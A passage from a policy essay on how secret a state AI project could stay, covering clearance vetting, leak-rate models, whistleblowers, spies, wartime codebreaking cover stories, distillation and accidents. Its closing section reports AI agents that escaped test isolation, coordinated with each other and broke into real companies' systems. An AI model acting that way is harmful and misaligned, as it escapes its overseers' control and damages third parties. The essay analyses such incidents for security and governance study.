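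The government's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives a shorter average, 57 days for Top Secret investigations in early 2026, the fastest in over a decade. But that average covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that much of the data for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took.

AI may shorten the wait. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the government's efforts to automate parts of the work. But even if investigations took no time, the other two stages in ClearanceJobs' figures would still take 146 days. A government in a hurry could waive its own rules, as Groves did for Oppenheimer. Vetting can also attract attention, because investigators often interview an applicant's friends and former colleagues.

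Nationality is a bigger obstacle. American clearances normally require citizenship, and the intelligence agencies also want recruits with no conflicting allegiance. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures are several years old, and a first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace or current citizenship. Still, a project that hired only people with American first degrees would have excluded almost two thirds of these researchers.

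The Manhattan Project relied heavily on scientists born abroad. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a spy, but Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also spied at Los Alamos, were born in New York. A ban on people born abroad would have kept out one of these three spies along with many of the laboratory's best physicists. An AI project with such a ban would also exclude many people who knew which colleagues had joined and could guess why.

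Low pay is easier to fix. Ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, while in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. A government laboratory could not match such offers, but a joint venture like the one Aschenbrenner imagined could pay staff through its private partners. Matching the shares that AI companies give their employees would be harder, because a secret project has no rising share price.

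Researchers would also give up public credit. James Ellis died a few weeks before GCHQ announced his work on public-key cryptography. Someone who spends five years on a classified AI project may have no work from those years to show their next employer, and their earlier publications will be out of date.

A project could offer researchers more chips or a better model than they could use anywhere else. But its recruiters would have to tell candidates something about the chips or the model, and some candidates would then turn the job down. If half did, the project would have to tell 600 people to hire 300.

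### What outsiders could infer from the staff

A project's recruiting mostly gives outsiders evidence that the project exists, and only a few signals would suggest how well its systems perform.

| What outsiders notice | What it suggests | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers stop publishing | Secret work may exist. This is weak evidence now that companies publish so little | Feasibility, capability and method |
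| Well-known researchers leave together for an unnamed employer | A serious project exists. Their specialities may suggest its goal | Whether it is succeeding |
| An agency requests many new clearances for AI staff | A project exists, and roughly how large it is | Whether it is succeeding |
| A project adds chips but stops hiring researchers | Its models may be doing the research | How good the models are, and how the project built them |
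| Staff resign and warn of danger | The systems may have an alarming ability | Exact performance and method |

The last two signals are ambiguous. A project might stop hiring because it ran out of money for salaries, and people sometimes resign over what they expect a system to do in future.

### A model of how secrets leak

Staff can also reveal a secret by talking about it. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret before someone reveals it. He mainly wanted to show that some conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, would require an implausible number of people to stay silent.

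The model assumes that each person has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing the secret in any year, whether on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If *N* people keep the secret for *t* years, the expected number of leaks is *p* × *N* × *t*. In a simplified form of the model, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − exp(−*pNt*)

Here exp(−*pNt*) is the chance that nobody leaks. It shrinks towards zero as the group grows or time passes.

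Grimes estimated *p* from three real secrets that insiders exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People | Years | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's collection of internet users' data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
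| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Even at that rate, if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known that the Moon landings were fake, the secret would have had a 95 percent chance of coming out within four years. A group that wanted to keep the risk below 5 percent for ten years could have no more than 1,257 members.

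An AI project with 5,000 staff would accumulate 25,000 person-years of work in five years. At the lowest leak rate, that gives 0.10 expected leaks and about a 10 percent chance of exposure. At the same rate, the Manhattan Project's peak workforce of 125,000, kept up for two years, gives about one expected leak and a 64 percent chance of exposure. Grimes's own equation gives 55 percent for the Manhattan Project because it caps expected leaks at one a year for a group of any size.

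Using the FBI rate instead raises the AI project's chance of exposure from 10 percent to over 99 percent. The model is therefore of very little use for estimating how long a particular project could stay secret.

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also objected that Grimes drew conclusions from three cases and guessed how many people were involved. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. Robbins also noticed a calculus error that made the total chance of exposure fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the error, which had not affected the results for groups of constant size.

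Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that the sample has the same bias as the historical record, since all three secrets came out. This makes people look less discreet than they are. Counting an agency's whole staff as knowing the secret has the opposite effect. If only 300 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, the leak rate would be 100 times higher. Grimes thinks the inflated headcounts probably matter more than the biased sample, but nobody can check this.

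Two of the programmes described earlier give mixed results. Biopreparat, with 30,000 staff for 15 years, would have had an 84 percent chance of exposure at the lowest rate, and a defector did expose it in the fifteenth year. If China's EUV project had 5,000 staff for six years, its chance of exposure at the same rate was only 12 percent, but insiders revealed it. Both cases have the same bias as Grimes's three.

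### Loose talk and serious leaks

Hagen's most important objection is that a single leak often fails to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney of the NSA also revealed relevant information. Few people paid much attention until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, produced proof in 2013. Doctors had openly described the Tuskegee experiment in medical journals for years. A group that included a Public Health Service employee sent two leading newspapers an editorial condemning it, and nothing happened.

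The Manhattan Project's 1,500 recorded leaks support Hagen's objection. Spread across 250,000 person-years, they amount to 6 leaks per thousand people per year, about 1,500 times Grimes's lowest rate. That assumes the project stayed at its peak size for two years. If it had done so for three, the rate would still be nearly 1,000 times Grimes's. There were about two leaks a day, so the secret would hardly have lasted a day if any one of them could have exposed the bomb, but most loose talk revealed very little.

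Serious leaks were much rarer. The three Los Alamos spies named earlier amount to a rate of 12 per million people per year, about three times Grimes's lowest rate. That suggests his figure is a reasonable guess for serious leaks, although three people are very weak evidence. The rate was much higher among those who knew the most, since all three spies worked in the laboratory that designed the bomb.

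How much a leak matters also depends on who hears it. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, counts a conspiracy as exposed only when a reputable news source has affirmed that it existed. A foreign intelligence service needs much less evidence than a newspaper. It can combine a careless remark with a satellite image and a list of missing researchers, and act on a conclusion that a newspaper would not print. Grimes's rate is therefore probably too low for a project whose main aim is to keep its secrets from a rival.

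### Why AI research may be harder to detect than a weapons programme

An outsider looking for AI research may need to rely on people more than one looking for a weapons programme. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers how governments could enforce an international ban on research that makes AI more capable. Only data centres and chips have a notable physical footprint, and the research can be done with few chips. According to an analysis Scher cites, developers had worked out about half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. That is more computing than most people own, but Scher knows of no way to reliably find every group of chips that size.

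Even a strict treaty might not prevent such work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. A hidden team could stay within that limit and still have twice the computing power needed to develop about half of the methods in those two models. The proposal would also ban the research itself, but inspectors would have to detect it.

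A small team would still struggle to test its best ideas. The benefits of some of the most important improvements depend on scale, and the chips needed for large tests would make the team easier to detect. So a government might hide early research in an ordinary office but have to run the last stages in a facility that satellites could see. If it already had a large acknowledged data centre, it could run the final tests there without building anything new.

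Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a ban, and puts whistleblowers at the top of those aimed at covert projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, having inspectors interview researchers, and running sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. The list also includes lie detector tests, which the CIA and the NSA require for their staff, though scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening.

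A reward like this would probably work best if a foreign government or international body paid it. A state running a secret project doesn't want to reward people who expose it and could imprison them. Without a treaty, an engineer who took a foreign government's money to describe such a project would be a spy under their own country's law.

### Whistleblowers

People who expose official secrets often complain internally first. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to superiors about problems with the FBI's forensic tests before going public. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee experiment, first raised concerns with managers, who did not take them seriously. Thomas Drake of the NSA alerted Congress and tried other official channels before going to a reporter. All three might not have gone public if someone in authority had acted on their complaints.

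A government could therefore protect an AI project's secrets by taking staff complaints seriously, for instance through the protected reporting that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed. It would have to brief the investigators, but a few more cleared officials are probably less risky than an employee who feels ignored.

AI staff may have stronger reasons to speak out than most weapons scientists, because many of them believe their work could end in catastrophe. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have already described their fears about unreleased models to Axios. Someone who wants to warn the public about a dangerous system has to explain what it can do, but could leave out the training recipe to avoid helping others build it. Such a whistleblower would threaten the secrecy of a project's capabilities more than the secrecy of its methods.

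### Spies

A spy can do more damage than a whistleblower because the government may not know it has lost the secret. American officials learned from the newspapers what Snowden had taken, but they did not discover what Fuchs had given away until years later. A government that wrongly believes its AI project is secret may keep paying for precautions that no longer protect anything and plan around a lead it has already lost.

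An insider usually needs good access to steal a project's methods. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Compartmentalization makes such theft harder, since no single employee needs to see the whole training process.

Compartmentalization is less useful for keeping capabilities secret. Staff use a project's models in their daily work, as Anthropic's employees did with its unreleased Model 2, and soon learn what the models can do. An engineer who has never seen the training code could tell a foreign government that a model now finishes a month's work in an afternoon. The project could restrict its best model to a few people, but the rest would work more slowly.

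Foreign services can also gather evidence without recruiting anyone on the project. Scher suggests tracing payments for hiring or for renting AI chips, intercepting communications, and talking to people close to the researchers. The government could respond by restricting its employees' travel, phones and friendships. China imposed some of these restrictions on the staff of its EUV project. But strict rules make it harder to hire researchers, especially when they can work on similar problems at a private company without such restrictions.

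### Fewer people to keep the secret

Frontier AI has so far needed a large staff, but AI companies are trying to automate most of their research, and a government project that succeeded in this could manage with far fewer people. At Grimes's lowest rate, cutting the staff from 5,000 to 50 would reduce the chance of exposure over five years from about 10 percent to 0.1 percent. At the FBI rate, the chance would fall from over 99 percent to 6 percent. Ross points out that arguments about people's inability to keep quiet cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members.

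Scher expects automation to help both sides. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers. But inspectors could monitor AI systems much more closely than people, with fewer legal and moral objections. This helps only if inspectors can find the computers, and they may not be able to if the project is covert.

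The simple calculation also exaggerates the benefit of a smaller staff. It assumes that each person is as likely to leak as before, but a foreign service could concentrate on recruiting one of the remaining 50, who would know much more than the average employee did. The AI systems replacing the other staff would also need chips, and the data centers housing them might make the project easier to spot in satellite images, even if less information came out through employees.

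AI systems can also expose a project, as OpenAI's unreleased models did when they broke into Hugging Face. A government would have to prevent such incidents as well as staff leaks.

People who had left the project would also be a security risk. A project that shrank from 5,000 staff to 50 would have 4,950 former employees who remembered what they had worked on. Many of them could guess that the project no longer needed them because it had succeeded.

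## Records of use: what operating a secret capability reveals

Even if nobody on a secret project ever talks, the government may give the secret away by using what it built. The atomic bomb stopped being secret at Hiroshima, the first time the United States used it against an enemy. A government can use most secret capabilities many times, but each use carries some risk that a rival will work out what is happening. A government that wants to keep the secret can avoid this risk only by not using the capability, which makes it nearly worthless.

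Britain and the United States faced this problem daily during the Second World War, while reading many of their enemies' coded messages. They called the intelligence from the most important ciphers Ultra. Much of it came from Enigma, the machine that German forces used to scramble their radio traffic. If the Germans had learned that Enigma was unsafe, they could have strengthened it, and the Allies would have lost their best source.

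### The rules for using Ultra

Hinsley (1993) estimates in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years. Harry Hinsley had worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Nobody can test such an estimate, but the Allies clearly thought Ultra was worth protecting, even when this meant giving up chances to attack.

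In June 1943 the American War Department accepted Britain's security rules as part of an agreement to share codebreaking (American War Department, 1943). Normally only the commanders of armies and air forces and a few of their senior staff could read Ultra messages, and they had to burn each one after acting on it. If subordinates needed to act on the intelligence, the commander had to rewrite it as an ordinary order, without the exact time, date or place of the enemy's operation. Pilots could learn only what a reconnaissance flight or another source might have revealed.

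The rules also barred commanders from striking a particular ship or position that Ultra had revealed unless they had also sent out reconnaissance. "A momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source, because losing it on one front would hurt the Allies on all of them.

In the Mediterranean, Britain used Ultra to sink supply ships bound for Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa, at times up to 60 percent of them. Before each attack, a British aircraft or submarine had to sight the ship and send a radio report that the enemy would overhear. Its crew did not know why their commanders had sent them there. Hinsley recalled that the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the area, when it had 25, and a large reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft.

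The deception kept Ultra secret, but the Germans still knew they were losing ships and could respond without discovering Ultra. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), a lecture of the same title from the year before, describes how Germany responded to the losses in late 1941 by sending more aircraft and submarines to the Mediterranean. These neutralised the British base on Malta and, for a time, cancelled out the value of the shipping intelligence.

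Britain needed a different cover story in the Atlantic, where it mainly used Ultra to steer convoys away from German submarines. The submarines saw fewer and fewer convoys even as more of them went to sea, and reconnaissance flights could not explain this. Britain therefore told its airmen to say, if the Germans captured and questioned them, that it had radar that could find a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away. The Germans held inquiries into whether Enigma was safe, but their cipher experts insisted that it was, and the navy blamed the radar.

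The precautions made Ultra slower to use. An American study from the end of the war, now in the records of the NSA, describes the special units that received Ultra at field headquarters and the 28 officers who explained it to American commanders in Europe. The units at army headquarters had to decode messages by hand, although a unit with a cipher machine could handle at least three times as many. The rule dated from the fighting in North Africa, where the enemy might have overrun a unit and captured its machine. Some officers spent much of their time travelling to another headquarters to collect Ultra, and some of it may have arrived too late to act on. A secret AI model on an isolated network could have similar problems, since commanders who must send every question through a cleared officer will ask fewer questions.

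Germany never found out about Ultra, which Britain hid behind cover stories, and the public did not learn of it until the 1970s. However, the Soviet Union knew by 1943 because an agent at Bletchley Park was handing over decoded messages. Britain was also giving the Soviets summaries of the same intelligence and attributing it to disloyal German officers, but the agent had exposed that cover story.

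### Codebreaking against Japan

American codebreaking against Japan came much closer to exposure. On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the Chicago Tribune reported that the US Navy had known about Japan's plan of attack in advance. The article did not mention codes, but it listed Japanese warships by name. According to *Secrecy and Leaks* (Prados 2017), its details matched a secret message from Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, so closely that they repeated the message's mistakes. A Tribune reporter, Stanley Johnston, had seen the information while travelling home on a navy ship.

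The government's attempt to prosecute drew more attention to the story. Time's *Navy v. Tribune* pointed out that telling Japan where its own fleet was gave away no secret, and that the government would not say what secret the newspaper had revealed. A careful reader of Time could have guessed what the secret was. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, then refused to let intelligence officers testify, because a trial would keep the story in the news and give Japan more chances to notice it. The grand jury, which never learned what damage the Tribune's article might have done, declined to indict anyone.

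Historians disagree about whether Japan noticed the Tribune story. Japan changed an important naval code on 15 August, only two months after an earlier change, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Midway Story Never Ends* (2007) recounts that American codebreakers blamed the Tribune. They needed almost four months to read the new version. The historian Elliot Carlson told Rosenberg-Douglas (2017), in *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code*, that the code change was unconnected to the story. Japan changed parts of the code every few months throughout the war. Carlson argued that its navy would have switched to a completely different system if it had known that the Americans were reading this one. His explanation seems more likely, since the codebreakers had little evidence beyond the timing, though it is hard to rule out that the article made someone in Tokyo more cautious.

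The following April, the codebreakers read a message that gave the times and route of a flight by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. *Operation Vengeance* (Cox, 2018) describes how American fighters flew a roundabout 600-mile route to meet his plane and shot it down. Such an accurate interception was hard to pass off as luck. According to HistoryNet, Nimitz knew that Japan might change the code, but he judged that it had nobody of similar stature to replace Yamamoto. The gain would therefore last much longer than the "momentary" kind dismissed in Ultra's rules.

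As a cover story, Nimitz's staff told the pilots that Australian lookouts hidden in the jungle had reported the flight. The pilots soon guessed the truth, and some talked. HistoryNet recounts that two gave interviews to an Associated Press correspondent, whose story would have revealed how well the Americans could read Japan's codes. In September the army questioned the mission's leader, Major John Mitchell, under oath about whether he had given details to another reporter. The transcript is in NCISA History's *Security of Ultra Secret Information* (1943). The navy was so angry about the leaks that it reduced Mitchell's proposed Medal of Honor to a lesser award.

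Japan kept using the same family of codes. Newspapers printed the true story of Yamamoto's death within days of Japan's formal surrender in September 1945 (N.Z. Press Association, *Yamamoto's End*).

The Americans did lose one Japanese code through their own carelessness. In September 1944 General Marshall wrote to Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, to ask him not to reveal the codebreaking during the campaign. Marshall explained that American spies had secretly searched Japanese offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers (NSA, 1944). Japan responded by changing the code its military attachés used worldwide, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one. The spies may not have known that their own side could read the old code, which is a risk of telling very few people about a secret.

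### An illustration: a hundred uses

The more often a government uses a secret capability, the more likely it is to be exposed. Suppose each use carries an independent 1 percent chance of exposure. The chance of keeping the secret through 100 uses is then 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and after 69 uses the secret is as likely to be out as not. If a good cover story cuts the risk to 0.1 percent per use, the chance of keeping the secret through 100 uses rises to about 90 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real risk for a secret AI.

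The same arithmetic helps explain why the Allies let some targets go. If a capability's future uses are worth $10 billion, and using it once carries a 1 percent chance of losing them, that use costs $100 million on average. The government should then use the capability only when it expects to gain more than that.

An AI capability may lose its value much faster than Ultra did. If private companies are likely to sell something equally good within a year, the government has fewer valuable future uses to protect and more reason to act while it is still ahead. If those future uses are worth only $1 billion, any use that gains more than $10 million is worth the risk of exposure. Rapid industry progress would therefore encourage a government to use its secret AI often, which would make early exposure more likely.

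In practice, uses are rarely independent. One convoy that avoids a group of submarines looks like luck, but after several months of missed convoys, the Germans held an inquiry. The risk from each use can therefore grow as a pattern emerges.

### Stuxnet and the Shadow Brokers

Codebreakers could listen to German radio messages without leaving anything in German hands, but a cyberattack usually places the attacker's software on the victim's computers, where experts may find and analyze it.

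Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it damaged machines that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. It changed the machines' speed while showing their operators normal readings, so the damage looked like a series of ordinary faults. But the worm spread well beyond the plant. In June 2010 a small security company in Belarus found it while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. Within months, private researchers had worked out what kind of equipment it attacked and how. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaws the worm had used. Journalists later attributed the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

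Stuxnet stayed hidden while it was doing damage, but the discovery of one stray copy exposed nearly everything about the weapon except who had made it. That ended both feasibility secrecy and method secrecy, because other governments learned that software could destroy industrial machinery and had a working example to study.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. The public still does not know who the group was or how it got the tools. One of the tools it released in April 2017, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Many organisations had still not installed the fix in May, when attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

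The NSA may have revealed some of its hacking tools by using them, before the Shadow Brokers leaked them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which others have linked to China, had been using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers' first release. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools from an NSA attack it had observed.

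An AI that finds flaws in software would be harder to expose in this way. A victim who captures one of its tools does not get the model that wrote it, and the model can write another. The victim might not realise that an AI was involved, since skilled people also find new flaws. A sudden run of attacks that each used a different, previously unknown flaw would be more suspicious.

### How much each use of a secret AI would show

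The table sorts possible uses of a secret AI from the least visible to the most.

| Use | What outsiders could see | What they could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis and research | Almost nothing, apart from the data centre | Very little until the results appear in something else |
| Military planning | Decisions that seem unusually well informed | The state has some advantage, which may or may not be AI |
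| Cyber operations | Break-ins, and sometimes the tools | A lower limit on capability, and perhaps how the tools work |
| Published science | A result that anyone can check | A lower limit on capability |
| Economic deployment | Products, or the model's own answers | Performance in detail, if outsiders can question the model |

Internal research may be both the most valuable of these uses and the least visible. Britain benefited from Ultra only by acting on it, and the enemy could see those actions. But a laboratory whose AI helps build better AI can increase its lead for months without doing anything to a rival. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that companies should disclose how much AI is speeding up their own research, partly so that a runaway cycle of improvement could not happen in secret. A state project could keep this information inside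 the government.

Using a secret AI for military planning would require cover stories like those for Ultra. If the AI predicted where a rival's submarines would be, the navy could send an aircraft to "discover" them before acting on the prediction. A government could explain its success more easily today than Britain could in 1941, because a rival knows that armies have satellites, human analysts and commercial AI models. The rival might blame any of these, or start looking for a spy among its own officers.

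A government would struggle to hide an AI's role in published science for long. It could release a proof under the names of human mathematicians, but they would have to explain it to colleagues, and a steady stream of famous results from the same few people would attract questions. The government could avoid this by keeping the results secret, but it would then lose any prestige or wider benefit from them.

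Economic deployment reveals little if the government uses the model only internally, for instance to detect tax fraud, but far more if members of the public can query it themselves.

### Copying through public access

The most detailed public evidence of distillation that Toner described is a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts. At about 670 exchanges per account, many could have passed for ordinary customers' accounts. Stricter controls would catch more of this copying but also block some legitimate users, whom AI companies want to keep.

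Distillation gives a rival training data that lets it shorten or skip some stages of its own work, but it does not copy the whole model. Toner thought distillation was probably not the main reason Chinese companies had stayed close behind American ones, and pointed to their own innovations and other forms of theft.

If a state project gave nobody outside the government access to its model, a rival could neither test the model nor train on its answers. The rival would have to depend on spies, stolen files and whatever it could infer from how the model was used. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company developed its technology. Toner noted that a valuable training secret may fit in one sentence.

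Wide use inside a government would weaken the protection. A spy with one official account could ask 670 questions, as the average account in Anthropic's report did. That would be too few to train a competitive model, but it could be enough to test the system's capabilities reasonably well. A project that wanted to keep its capabilities secret would therefore have to limit access among its own officials.

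### How agencies' use of AI became public

American defence and intelligence agencies already use frontier models, and the public has learned about some of this from the Pentagon and OpenAI. In December 2025 Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini, to the department's roughly three million staff. OpenAI publicised its deal for classified networks.

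Other facts came out through a lawsuit and leaks. According to the published opinion in Anthropic's lawsuit, the Department of War allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, which suggests that some of its offices depended on them. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. VandeHei's reporting revealed how closely the NSA examines unreleased models.

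These disclosures reveal much more about which models the agencies use than about what the models achieve. The report on the Maduro raid, for example, did not establish what Claude had contributed. So the government has kept its capabilities partly secret, even though companies, courts and reporters have revealed that the work exists.

A rival can learn some of the missing information by renting the commercial version of the same model. It could not rent a state project's unsold model, but if news leaked that the military had used such a model in a raid, the rival would still learn that the model existed and that commanders trusted it with something important.

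### Accidents

A project can also reveal a capability that nobody decided to use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The public learned that hundreds of agents could work together against a real company.

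Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar break-ins by models from Meta and Google. Several companies were affected in one summer, so a state laboratory that ran such tests could easily make the same mistake.

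Accidents of this kind give rivals fairly good evidence, because nobody staged them to impress investors or frighten an enemy. They also show how a model behaves when its developers lose control of it, which a test score does not. But they are a poor measure of the model's skill unless outsiders know how well the victims defended their systems and how many attempts failed.

The companies investigated these incidents and disclosed them. A state project might say nothing, and its victim might see only an ordinary break-in by unknown hackers. The government could ask a domestic victim to keep quiet, much as the NSA asked AI companies to do about their encryption research. It would have less influence over a foreign victim, whose investigators might notice that the intruder worked faster, or in more places at once, than a human team could.

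If a secret model broke into a bank or power company in another country during a test, that country's government might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. The state that owned the model could explain the accident only by admitting that it had a system capable of this and had lost control of it.
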